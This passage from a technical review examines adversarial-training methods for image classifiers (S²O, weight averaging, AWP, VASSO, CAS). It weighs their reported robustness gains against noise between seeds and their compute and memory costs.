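Here $a$ holds the layer's inputs (the activations of the previous layer), and $G$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The average of this product over many images doesn't exactly equal the product of the two averages, but Jin and colleagues follow earlier work in averaging the factors separately, as if they were independent. This leaves two matrices with a million entries each, and the inverse of their Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of their inverses.

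**The penalty.** S²O drops $G$ and keeps the activation factor $M=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$. It inverts $M$ and rescales the result so that the diagonal entries are 1:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{(M^{-1})_{ij}}{\sqrt{(M^{-1})_{ii}\,(M^{-1})_{jj}}}$$

If $J$ is the usual adversarial training loss, the new objective is

$$J+\alpha\big(\|A_{\text{clean}}\|_F^2+\|A_{\text{attacked}}\|_F^2\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

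If the Hessian did factorise, the squared Frobenius norm of the full correlation matrix would be the product of the squared norms of its two normalised factors. Lowering one factor's norm would then lower the full norm, provided the other factor's norm didn't grow. Jin and colleagues don't test whether it grows. In the last layer, $G$ has no inverse, because adding the same number to every class score leaves the cross-entropy unchanged. An estimate of the full correlation matrix would need a correction there, such as a small constant added to the diagonal.

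### A penalty on features

The penalty in the last layer depends on the features that enter the layer, not directly on the layer's weights. In practice, S²O therefore discourages features that respond to the same images.

The penalty can also penalise independent features. Suppose two independent features each have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The average of each squared feature is 2 and the average of their product is 1, so the off-diagonal entry of $A$ is −0.5. The entry is nonzero because $M$ is computed without subtracting the features' means. A network could therefore lower the penalty by making each feature active on fewer images.

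The released code takes a further shortcut, which Jin and colleagues describe in a 2022 appendix as a "fast approximate method" that directly penalises pairs of highly correlated activations. With two features this is nearly equivalent, because a two-by-two matrix and its inverse have correlations of equal size. With more features, an entry of $A$ describes how two features are related once the others are known, and it can be zero even if their ordinary correlation is high. Some shortcut, or an average over several mini-batches, is necessary for a ResNet-18, because one mini-batch of 128 images gives a matrix $M$ of rank at most 128, which has no inverse when there are 512 features.

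Jin and colleagues checked whether the weights became less correlated. They trained finished networks for another 50 epochs with noise and a tiny learning rate, and treated the 50 resulting sets of weights as samples. Both this estimate and the Laplace approximation gave lower correlations for networks trained with S²O. The sampling estimate is rough, though, because with 50 samples even independent weights would show chance correlations of about 0.14, and weights from successive epochs aren't independent samples.

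### Gains under PGD and AutoAttack

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a ResNet-18, adding S²O to PGD training raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.77% to 55.11%. Under AutoAttack the gain was half as large, from 47.1% to 48.3%. Jin and colleagues also varied the penalty weight $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD-20, training images | PGD-20, test images | Gap between training and test |
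| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 82.41 | 47.1 | 62.33 | 52.77 | 9.56 |
| 0.05 | 83.22 | 48.5 | 61.99 | 53.82 | 8.17 |
| 0.1 | 83.65 | 48.3 | 61.50 | 55.11 | 6.39 |
| 0.2 | 83.43 | 47.8 | 60.27 | 54.59 | 5.68 |
| 0.3 | 82.89 | 46.5 | 59.36 | 54.24 | 5.12 |
| 0.4 | 82.54 | 46.7 | 58.41 | 52.92 | 5.49 |

At $\alpha=0.3$, the gap between training and test accuracy is little more than half its size without the penalty, but accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.6 points lower. Two thirds of the reduction in the gap comes from lower accuracy on the training images. As $\alpha$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, test accuracy under PGD also falls, and the gap shrinks only because training accuracy falls faster. A PAC-Bayes bound limits this kind of gap, so even a correct theory wouldn't guarantee higher robust accuracy.

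Most of the experiments use $\alpha=0.3$. For PGD training on CIFAR-10, Jin and colleagues used 0.1, which gave the highest PGD accuracy on the test images. With 0.3, S²O would have made the network less robust under AutoAttack.

PGD overstates the benefit at this setting too. The gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack accuracy grows from 5.7 points without the penalty to 7.7 points at $\alpha=0.3$. One reason may be that the penalty changes the network's confidence in a way that makes cross-entropy a less effective target for an attack. CW-20 also takes 20 PGD steps, but uses them to raise a wrong class's score above the correct one's instead of raising the cross-entropy. In six comparisons based on TRADES, S²O gained 1.0 to 1.9 points under PGD-20 but only 0.5 to 0.8 under CW-20.

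Some of the improvement does seem to be real robustness. S²O raised accuracy from 62.63% to 63.87% on adversarial examples made on a separate network, which don't depend on the defended network's gradients. A test with BPDA, an attack that approximates gradients for parts of a network that have none, adds little evidence because the attack was weak in this setting. It left the ordinary PGD-trained network with 75.62% accuracy, compared with 52.77% under PGD-20.

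Jin and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only to attacked images. Accuracy under PGD-20 fell by 0.09 points, well within normal variation, while clean accuracy fell by 0.76 points. If the penalty on clean images has an effect, it is probably on clean accuracy.

### Which gains exceed the noise between runs

In 2022, Jin and colleagues omitted the standard deviations of their three runs because they were "very small (< 0.40%)". The 2026 paper lacks this remark and gives no spreads in its tables or appendix. Its figures for PGD training and TRADES are identical to those from 2022, so they don't count as a second measurement. Jin and colleagues' notes, published with the code, give one accuracy per setting and don't list the seeds.

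With three runs per method, a difference between two methods must exceed about 0.9 points to be significant if the spread across runs is 0.4, or about 0.34 points if the spread is 0.15. The table combines AutoAttack results from both papers. WRN stands for WideResNet-34-10. MART gives extra weight to misclassified images, and AVMixup trains on mixtures of clean images and attacked images whose perturbations have been exaggerated.

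| Network and dataset | Training method | Without S²O | With S²O | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 47.1 | 48.3 | +1.2 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 48.6 | 49.5 | +0.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRADES with weight perturbation | 51.7 | 52.4 | +0.7 |
| WRN, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 52.7 | 54.1 | +1.4 |
| WRN, CIFAR-10 | TRADES with weight perturbation | 56.2 | 55.9 | −0.3 |
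| WRN, CIFAR-10 | MART | 51.2 | 54.1 | +2.9 |
| WRN, CIFAR-10 | AVMixup | 39.7 | 39.3 | −0.4 |
| WRN, CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 26.9 | 27.6 | +0.7 |
| WRN, CIFAR-100 | TRADES with weight perturbation | 28.5 | 29.9 | +1.4 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 43.1 | 44.6 | +1.5 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 44.9 | 45.7 | +0.8 |

Five of the nine gains are clearly above 0.9 points, and the gain for TRADES on the ResNet-18 is borderline. All nine exceed 0.34. The changes average +1.0 over the eleven comparisons and are too consistent to attribute to seeds, even with a standard deviation of 0.4.

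Tuning and checkpoint selection could account for part of it. According to the notes with the code, the best results came between epochs 100 and 110 in some experiments and between 100 and 200 in others. For TRADES with weight perturbation on CIFAR-100, users also have to change constants from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.98 and 0.02, which neither paper mentions.

S²O did not improve the strongest CIFAR-10 baseline, TRADES with weight perturbation on the WideResNet. The score fell by 0.3 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. The Taylor method improved on the same baseline score by 1.2 points.

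The MART result looks odd in the other direction. Its gain under AutoAttack is 2.9 points, about three times its gain under PGD-20 or CW-20, whereas the other gains under AutoAttack are mostly smaller than those under PGD. The experiment would be worth repeating before anyone relies on this result.

### Transformers and newer baselines

The 2026 paper adds results for two vision transformers, ViT-B and DeiT-S, pre-trained on ImageNet and then adversarially trained for 40 epochs. On CIFAR-10, S²O raised ViT-B's AutoAttack accuracy from 48.33% to 48.97% and DeiT-S's from 47.26% to 48.36%. Only the DeiT-S gain would pass the stricter threshold.

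The gains were larger on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where ViT-B rose from 64.2% to 66.4% and DeiT-S from 60.2% to 63.6%. However, every Imagenette score in the paper is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests a test on 500 images. If so, the gains would be 11 and 17 images, and each score would have a sampling error of about two points. Testing the two networks in each comparison on the same images reduces the uncertainty in their difference, by an amount that depends on how often only one of them fails.

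With a million extra training images from a generative model, S²O added 0.4 points to an earlier network's 61.0% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 points to its 31.0% on CIFAR-100. These comparisons don't isolate the penalty's effect, because Jin and colleagues trained the finished networks for five more epochs with S²O but report no network trained for five more epochs without it.

S²O improved robustness more when added to AR-AT, a 2025 method that tries to preserve clean accuracy while making a network's internal features less sensitive to attacks. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.77% to 53.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.18% to 27.09% on CIFAR-100, with slightly lower clean accuracy on both. These gains are well beyond plausible seed noise. However, it is unclear whether Jin and colleagues retrained the AR-AT baseline, so differences in settings may have contributed.

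### Correlation is not variation between seeds

Despite its name, S²O doesn't target the variance of results across runs. The matrix $R$ describes hypothetical noise around one trained network, not how the weights or the accuracy differ when training starts from another seed. Two runs could both end with uncorrelated features and still differ in robust accuracy. This would be consistent with the PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the error of each network separately.

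The experiments don't fill this gap because, as with the Taylor method, a single limit of 0.40 points for all runs can't show whether the new method varies less than its baselines. Other researchers have since built on S²O, but there seems to be no independent replication that compares it with its baseline over several seeds. Such a replication could also test a simple penalty on correlated features, without the Laplace approximation, to show whether the rest of the derivation contributes anything.

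## Weight averaging and other ways to steady training

Weight averaging raises the robust accuracy of adversarial training about as much as S²O does, without injected noise or a correlation penalty. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) often adds a little more. Both methods mainly improve mean robust accuracy, and there is little evidence that either reduces variation between seeds.

### A running average of the weights

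Training proceeds as usual, but after each update the procedure also adjusts a second set of weights $\bar\theta$:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\gamma\,\bar\theta+(1-\gamma)\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights that training updates, and the decay $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The final network uses the averaged weights. In the simplest version, they don't affect training.

Suppose the best value of a weight is 1.0, but the learning rate is too large for the weight to settle there, so it alternates between 1.1 and 0.9. If the average starts at 1.0 and $\gamma=0.995$, the first update gives $0.995\times1.0+0.005\times1.1=1.0005$, and the next brings the average back to almost exactly 1.0. If the loss is $(\theta-1)^2$, the trained weight has a loss of 0.01 at every step, while the average has a loss near zero.

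If the weight instead varies randomly and independently at each step around 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average has a standard deviation of 0.005. Real weights change gradually, so averaging removes less of their variation.

A larger decay makes the average smoother but slower to reflect new weights. Wu and colleagues use 0.995, which averages over roughly the last 200 updates, or half an epoch on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao use 0.9995, which covers about 2,000 updates, or five epochs if they update the average after every mini-batch.

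### Why runs can still differ

Two runs can settle in different regions of weight space. Suppose a weight fluctuates around 1.0 in one run and around 3.0 in another. Averaging within each run gives 1.0 and 3.0, and if those two networks differ in robust accuracy, the difference remains. Averaging across the two runs may not help either, because the loss could be high at 2.0.

If the two sources of variation are independent, the variance across runs is roughly

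$$s^2\approx s_{\text{region}}^2+s_{\text{fluctuation}}^2 .$$

With standard deviations of 0.15 points between regions and 0.10 from fluctuation, the total is 0.18, which averaging can reduce to 0.15 at best. The mean can rise by much more, because fluctuation lowers accuracy in every run and averaging recovers that loss.

Weight averaging can considerably reduce the spread in robustness across runs when a few runs collapse. One epoch after a collapse, the weights from that epoch make up only 17% of the average with a decay of 0.9995, compared with 85% with a decay of 0.995. The larger decay therefore leaves more time to save a good checkpoint.

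### Six points more accuracy, no smaller spread

In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD training scores 44.33 ± 0.08 under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 without averaging and 50.49 ± 0.15 with it. The mean rises by about six points and the measured spread nearly doubles. With only three runs per method, the variance ratio would have to reach 19 to show that the spread really grew, and it is 3.5. Pooled over the benchmark's three datasets, the spread is 0.15 without averaging and 0.16 with it.

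With weight averaging, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.35% to 82.36%. Clean accuracy also seems to vary more across runs. The pooled variance ratio is 5.6, above the threshold of 4.3, but most of that comes from Tiny-ImageNet, where the spread rises from 0.19 to 0.97. This may be because the selection rule picks checkpoints from different stages of training in different runs.

Pan and Yao write that they average the weights for every method, but their memory measurements suggest that plain PGD training is the one exception. On CIFAR-10 it uses 1.30 GB, while each of the other 20 methods uses at least 1.39 GB. PGD training with averaging uses 0.08 or 0.09 GB more than plain PGD training on all three datasets, even though the larger images of Tiny-ImageNet raise total memory to about 4.5 GB. Extra copies of the weights would add a fixed amount like this, and the gap matches two copies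 of a ResNet-18 at about 0.045 GB each. Pan and Yao's project page also shows a separate settings file for each method alongside the shared one, so they could easily have turned averaging off for one method.

If so, comparing the faster methods with plain PGD training unfairly favours the faster methods, because only they used averaging. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the other 19 methods score higher than plain PGD training, one of them by only 0.01 points, but none scores higher than PGD training with averaging.

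Six points is also an unusually large gain. Wu and colleagues measured a gain of 1.12 points for the same architecture and dataset, from 48.81% to 49.93%. The averaged networks in the two papers are less than a point apart, so almost all of the discrepancy comes from the networks without averaging. Pan and Yao's 44.33% is close to the 43.19% that Wu and colleagues got from their final checkpoint, after robust overfitting. Wu and colleagues' best checkpoint probably came from the short peak in robustness after a sudden cut in the learning rate. Pan and Yao change the learning rate gradually, so there may be no such peak to select, and averaging may provide the gain that Wu and colleagues got from choosing the best checkpoint.

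For TRADES on a ResNet-18, weight averaging added 1.00 points on CIFAR-10, 0.90 on CIFAR-100 and 0.34 on Tiny-ImageNet. S²O added similar amounts to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 1.2 points with PGD training and 0.9 with TRADES. The baselines differ, so these gains don't show which method is better. S²O would be worth its complexity only if it still helped a network that already used weight averaging.

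Such gains often overlap. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that their soft-label method, ADR, adds 1.57 points to PGD training, while weight averaging and AWP together add 1.91. Combining all three adds 2.37 points, less than the two gains' sum of 3.48. Some methods do work better together. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues found that data augmentation can significantly raise robust accuracy when combined with weight averaging, contrary to earlier findings.

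### Training at the worst nearby weights

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is designed to keep the adversarial loss low for all weights near the current ones. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced it after measuring how the loss changes when the weights move in a random direction. The paper generated new adversarial examples for each shifted network, because examples made for the original weights understate the loss.

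In one CIFAR-10 run, test robustness peaked at epoch 103 of 200. The loss surface around the weights was flat until then and became sharper as the gap between training and test robustness grew. By the end, training robustness was 84% and test robustness was 43%. However, PGD training with early stopping had the flattest surface of the methods compared but not the highest test robustness, because its training robustness was only about 60%.

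If $\rho(w)$ is the adversarial loss at weights $w$, AWP solves

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le r\|w_l\|}\rho(w+v),$$

where $v_l$ is the change to layer $l$ and $r$ limits its size relative to the layer's weights. A fixed limit would not suit a ReLU network, because multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the output unchanged.

One training step works as follows. As an example, take a layer with two weights, $a=0.1$ and $b=1$, whose adversarial loss is $\tfrac12(100a^2+b^2)$.

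1. Attack the images with PGD, using the current weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, here $(10,1)$, and move the weights in that direction to raise the loss. With $r=0.05$, they move to $(0.15,\,1.005)$.
3. Compute the gradient at the shifted weights, which is $(15,\,1.005)$.
4. Restore the original weights and apply the new gradient to them. With a learning rate of 0.005, the result is $(0.025,\,0.995)$.

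An ordinary step would have ended at $(0.05,\,0.995)$. AWP makes the correction 50% larger in the sharply curved direction and hardly changes it in the flat one.

Random noise has no such effect in this example. For a quadratic loss, the average gradient over zero-mean noise equals the gradient without noise, so the noise doesn't change the average update. It favours flat regions only where the curvature varies. Noise is also much less likely to point in a harmful direction. In a network with 11 million weights, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.0003 with the gradient, so to first order it changes the loss by about 0.03% as much as an AWP shift of the same length.

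Wu and colleagues, who set $r$ to 0.005, report the following AutoAttack scores:

| Network and dataset | PGD training | With averaging | With averaging and AWP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.81 | 49.93 | 50.72 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 52.12 | 53.97 | 55.01 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 24.95 | 26.27 | 27.36 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 28.45 | 30.22 | 30.73 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 18.06 | 19.30 | 19.58 |
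| WideResNet-34-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 20.76 | 22.77 | 23.22 |

Weight averaging adds a mean of 1.6 points, and AWP adds another 0.7. If these are single runs with a spread of 0.2, a difference needs to exceed about 0.55 points to be significant. All the gains from averaging exceed this, but only three of the six from AWP do. With TRADES on a ResNet-18, adding AWP to averaging gained 0.15 points on CIFAR-10 and lost 0.03 on Tiny-ImageNet. The table doesn't report spreads, so it can't show whether AWP reduces the variation between seeds.

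*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) varied the size of the weight perturbation and found that small perturbations improved the best checkpoint somewhat, while large ones made it considerably less robust. The paper attributes most of AWP's benefit to suppressing robust overfitting. If so, AWP should help less in a run that stops early.

### Less noise in the worst-case direction

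Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) applies the same idea to ordinary training. It shifts the weights by a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Like AWP, it takes the direction from a single mini-batch.

In *VASSO*, Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2025) argue that this direction is too noisy, because a shift that raises the loss on one mini-batch can lower it on another. When they took the direction from a different mini-batch than the one used for the update, SAM's improvement almost vanished. Adding Gaussian noise to the gradient that sets the direction also reduced the improvement.

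Their method replaces the mini-batch gradient $g_t$ with a running average:

$$d_t=(1-\theta)\,d_{t-1}+\theta\,g_t$$

Here $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1, not the weights. The method shifts the weights along $d_t$ but still updates them with an ordinary mini-batch gradient. "Stability" in this paper means a small error in the estimated sharpness of the loss. In long runs, the theoretical upper bound on that error is about $\sqrt\theta$ times SAM's, or 63% of it for $\theta=0.4$.

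VASSO's steadier direction raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images from 96.58 ± 0.10% to 96.77 ± 0.09%. When 75% of the training labels were randomly changed, the gain was much larger, from 75.36 ± 0.42% to 85.02 ± 0.39%, and the spread stayed about the same.

These experiments don't involve adversarial examples, so they don't show that VASSO would improve robustness. AWP could use the same running average, and training it with and without the average on several seeds would show whether a noisy direction limits AWP too.

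### Choosing among several attacks

A network may need to resist many kinds of attack, and training against one can weaken it against others. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) considers 21 attacks, including three with different limits on pixel changes and others that imitate fog, blur or JPEG compression. The researchers fine-tuned a robust network against one attack at a time for three epochs. Robust accuracy fell when summed over all pairs of training and test attacks.

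Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), uses one attack per training step. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks among slot machines with unknown payouts. For each attack $v$, CAS does the following:

1. It measures how fast the logarithm of the loss under $v$ has fallen over the attack's recent uses.
2. It adds credit for improvements against other attacks. Suppose the loss under blur fell from 2.0 to 1.6 between its last two uses, and 40% of the steps in that interval used fog. Fog then gets $0.4\times\ln(2.0/1.6)=0.09$, multiplied by the importance assigned to blur.
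3. It converts the total reward $R_v$ into a score, where $N_v$ counts the uses of $v$ and $N$ counts all uses:

$$\exp(\alpha R_v)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_v}}$$

CAS then draws an attack at random with probability proportional to its score times its importance. The second term favours attacks that CAS has rarely used. Step 2 assigns credit crudely, because fog would share the credit for the improvement even if it had made the network worse against blur.

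"Stabilising" here means keeping the weights from drifting so far towards one attack that the network loses its robustness to others. Wang and colleagues derive a limit on how far the weights can safely move, but CAS does not calculate or enforce it. Their convergence proof also assumes a strongly convex loss and a falling learning rate, while the experiments use a deep network and a fixed rate.

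They fine-tuned for ten epochs and repeated each experiment five times. The table gives the weighted average of robust accuracy over all 21 attacks. PCGrad computes gradients for every attack at every step and adjusts those that conflict.

| Choice of attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, fixed probabilities | 51.41 ± 0.40 | 27.53 ± 0.46 | 55.91 ± 0.73 |
| Fixed order | 51.23 ± 0.15 | 27.12 ± 0.30 | 53.03 ± 0.49 |
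| CAS | 51.79 ± 0.35 | 27.99 ± 0.37 | 57.76 ± 0.67 |
| All attacks (PCGrad) | 52.07 ± 0.15 | 28.14 ± 0.16 | 57.58 ± 0.36 |

CAS has a higher mean than random choice on all three datasets, but only the 1.85-point gain on SVHN is significant on its own. The reward may matter little on CIFAR-10. Reducing $\alpha$ from 10 to 1, which makes the score depend much less on the reward, lowered the average by just 0.11 points.

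CAS has a slightly smaller spread than random choice on each dataset, but the differences could easily be due to chance. PCGrad is steadier than CAS. Its pooled variance is about a quarter as large, a difference that is significant under the variance-ratio test. PCGrad doesn't choose attacks at random, which removes one source of variation. Using the attacks in a fixed order also removes this source, and it gave a smaller spread than random choice on every dataset, but a lower mean.

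All five runs of each method started from the same pre-trained network, which the paper lists with a spread of zero. The measured spreads therefore include only variation from the ten epochs of fine-tuning, and repeating the pre-training with new seeds could make them larger.

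## What the methods and the repeated runs cost in compute

Adversarial training takes several times as much compute as ordinary training because it runs an attack before every weight update. Penalties and weight perturbations add more compute, and measuring the spread across runs multiplies the total by the number of seeds. On a large network, five runs of the Taylor method take as much compute as seven runs of TRADES, the method it extends.

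### Counting passes

A forward pass computes the network's output, and a backward pass computes gradients from it. Wu and colleagues count 11 of each per update for ten-step PGD training, ten for the attack and one for the weights. Each attack step adds one forward and one backward pass, so seven-step PGD needs eight of each. FGSM needs two of each, and so does N-FGSM, because drawing noise takes no gradient.

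Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) adds one pair to find its shift in the weights, which makes 12.

De Jorge and colleagues report that GradAlign takes three times as much compute as FGSM, or about six pairs of forward and backward passes. The FGSM update uses two pairs. The penalty compares the gradients at two points, which takes two more, and differentiating those gradients takes the rest.

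A forward and backward pass takes less compute in an attack step than in a weight update, because the attack needs the gradient only with respect to the pixels, while the update also needs it with respect to the weights. As a rough rule, the forward pass, carrying the gradient back through the layers, and computing the weight gradients each take one unit of compute, so an attack step takes 2 units and an update takes 3.

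| Training | Pairs of passes per update | Units per update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1 | 3 |
| FGSM, N-FGSM | 2 | 5 |
| GradAlign | about 6 | about 15 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 23 |
| PGD, 10 steps, with AWP | 12 | 26 |

By this count, AWP should add 3/23, or 13%, to the compute needed for PGD training. Wu and colleagues timed it on two networks and three datasets, and training time rose by between 12% and 14% each time. Their own soft-label method, ADR, needs one extra forward pass, which should add 4%, and the measured increase was between 1.5% and 6%.

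### Why differentiating a gradient takes memory

During a forward pass, the software stores each layer's output for the backward pass. The backward pass produces its own intermediate values, which the software normally discards after use. If the training loss contains a gradient, the software must keep those values too, because it has to differentiate the backward pass as well.

Take a network with one weight $w$ and one input $x$, and a loss of $a^3$ with $a=wx$. For $w=2$ and $x=1$, the forward pass stores $a=2$. The backward pass computes $3a^2=12$ and multiplies it by $w$ to get the gradient with respect to the input, $g=24$. Ordinary training could now forget the 12. A penalty on $g$ needs its derivative with respect to the weight,

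$$\frac{dg}{dw}=6a\,x\,w+3a^2=24+12=36,$$

and the 12 appears in it. In a deep network there is such a value for every unit in every layer and every image in the mini-batch, so the memory for stored values can roughly double.

Memory can also grow for a simpler reason, which is that a loss comparing outputs on clean and attacked images requires training to store the layer outputs for both. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, FGSM uses 1.39 GB on CIFAR-10, while NuAT, which compares outputs, uses 1.90 GB, almost as much as GradAlign's 2.01 GB.

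FGSM-PGI needs extra memory because it saves a perturbation for every training image. At four bytes per value, one set of perturbations takes 0.6 GB for CIFAR-10 and 4.9 GB for Tiny-ImageNet. The memory needed grows with the dataset, and a smaller mini-batch doesn't reduce it. For ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, one set would take about 770 GB, far more than a single graphics processor holds.

### Measured overheads

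The papers used different hardware and software, so timings can be compared reliably only within one paper. An epoch of PGD training for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 takes 309 seconds in the paper on S²O, the penalty on correlated weights, and 81 seconds in Wu and colleagues' paper. S²O adds 59 seconds to the 309, an overhead of 19%. Using the 81 seconds as the baseline would wrongly give 73%.

The table gives seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10. The WideResNet-34-10 figures for the Taylor method come from one A100 GPU, and those for AWP from one RTX A6000.

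| Network | Training | Seconds per epoch | Extra time | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 1,666 | – | 12.9 GB |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Taylor, first-order penalty | 2,161 | 30% | 20.6 GB |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Taylor, both penalties | 2,362 | 42% | 26.4 GB |
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 309 | – | – |
| ResNet-18 | S²O, attacked images only | 340 | 10% | – |
| ResNet-18 | S²O | 368 | 19% | – |
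| ResNet-18 | PGD | 81 | – | – |
| ResNet-18 | AWP | 92 | 14% | – |
| WideResNet-34-10 | PGD | 575 | – | – |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 650 | 13% | – |

Jin and colleagues list the Taylor method's increased time and memory use as a limitation. The memory may matter more than the time, because TRADES fits on a 24 GB card and the full Taylor method does not. Halving the mini-batch would make it fit, but smaller batches make failed TRADES runs more likely. Summing the gradients of two half-batches before each update would avoid most of that risk, although layers that compute batch statistics would still compute them over each half-batch.

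The second-order penalty is not worth the extra compute. It adds 5.8 GB and, over 200 epochs, 11 hours per run, and it changes robust accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.4 points.

S²O takes less compute because it uses only the last layer. Jin and colleagues found that dropping the clean images from the penalty roughly halves the overhead, probably because plain PGD training doesn't run clean images through the network. TRADES already does, so S²O may add relatively less compute there. Against attacks that limit the overall length of the change, S²O increased training time on CIFAR-10 by 25%, from 292 to 364 seconds.

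Pan and Yao report the total time for 100 epochs and the peak memory for each method:

| Method | CIFAR-10, seconds | CIFAR-10, GB | Tiny-ImageNet, seconds | Tiny-ImageNet, GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-FGSM | 1,941 | 1.39 | 8,163 | 4.56 |
| FGSM | 1,996 | 1.39 | 8,109 | 4.56 |
| LIET | 2,605 | 1.40 | 11,463 | 4.61 |
| FGSM-PGI | 2,647 | 2.54 | 11,200 | 18.57 |
| NuAT | 2,937 | 1.90 | 15,309 | 6.58 |
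| GradAlign | 5,612 | 2.01 | 35,944 | 6.76 |
| PGD | 6,954 | 1.30 | 28,575 | 4.47 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 | 1.39 | 28,573 | 4.56 |

Small differences in these times mean little. N-FGSM requires slightly more computation than FGSM but took 3% less time on CIFAR-10. LIET took 11% longer on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, although the two datasets have the same number of images and the same image size.

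Weight averaging added only 1% to the time on CIFAR-10 and nothing measurable on Tiny-ImageNet, so it is the obvious thing to try before any method that needs more compute.

PGD training takes 3.5 times as long as FGSM training on both datasets. The unit count gives a ratio of 4.6 for ten PGD steps and 3.4 for seven. Pan and Yao don't state how many steps they used, so they may have used fewer than ten. The time every method spends loading data and checking checkpoints would also lower the ratio.

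GradAlign's training time is harder to explain. It takes 2.8 times as long as FGSM on CIFAR-10, close to de Jorge and colleagues' figure, but 4.4 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet, where it is slower than multi-step PGD training, which defeats the purpose of a single-step method. Fixed overheads can't fully explain the increase, because they would have changed the ratio for PGD as well. Software routines for second derivatives may run less efficiently on larger images.

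### The price of knowing the spread

A 200-epoch run on the WideResNet takes 93 GPU-hours with TRADES and 131 with the full Taylor method. Five Taylor runs take about as much compute as seven TRADES runs (656 and 648 GPU-hours).

Comparing two methods requires repeated runs of both. The table gives the total training time in GPU-hours for comparisons of different sizes. Showing that the spread has halved takes roughly 14 runs per method, and confirming a reduction as small as ADR's takes roughly 50. The columns come from different hardware and training lengths, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable.

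| Runs per method | TRADES and Taylor, WideResNet-34-10 | PGD with averaging and N-FGSM, ResNet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 671 | 7 |
| 5 | 1,119 | 12 |
| 14 | 3,133 | 35 |
| 50 | 11,189 | 125 |

On one processor, 14 runs of each method would take more than four months for the WideResNet and a day and a half for the ResNet-18. Compute time is a fair reason not to measure the spread in robustness on large networks, but a weak one on small networks. A sensible compromise is to measure the spread on a ResNet-18 and run the large network three times, although the spread may not carry over.

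When two methods differ in cost, equal numbers of runs are not quite the best use of a budget. If both have the same spread, the difference between their means is most precise when

$$\frac{n_1}{n_2}=\sqrt{\frac{c_2}{c_1}},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs of each method and $c$ the cost of one run. PGD training with averaging costs 3.6 times as much as N-FGSM, so there should be about 1.9 N-FGSM runs for each PGD run. Four PGD runs and eight N-FGSM runs cost slightly less than five of each, and the variance of the difference is 6% lower. The gain is small, but it comes free.

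Repeated runs quickly become impractical on larger datasets. Wu and colleagues measured 4,356 seconds per epoch for PGD training of the WideResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, 7.6 times as long as on CIFAR-10. This is close to the factor of eight expected from twice as many images, each with four times as many pixels. Training for 200 epochs at that rate would take 242 hours, and running three seeds would take a month on one processor.

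Training on synthetic data takes even more compute. Pan and Yao write that leading networks now train on hundreds of millions of generated images. A single pass over 100 million images processes as many images as 2,000 epochs of CIFAR-10, or ten ordinary runs of 200 epochs. This would take the WideResNet 319 hours at Wu and colleagues' speed of 575 seconds per epoch. At that scale, the compute for a second seed could instead be used for a larger network or more data.

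### The price of evaluation

Croce and colleagues report how long AutoAttack takes on four networks from their leaderboard:

| Network and dataset | Robust accuracy | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, L2 budget | 78.80% | 15.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 62.82% | 11.8 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 28.84% | 6.6 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 25.31% | 1.6 |

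These times accompany results from four attack seeds per network, so a single evaluation may take only a quarter as long.

A more robust network takes longer to evaluate because each of the four attacks runs only on the images that survived the previous ones. For the two WideResNet-28-10 networks, the evaluation time divided by the number of surviving images is nearly the same, at 6.9 and 6.8 seconds.

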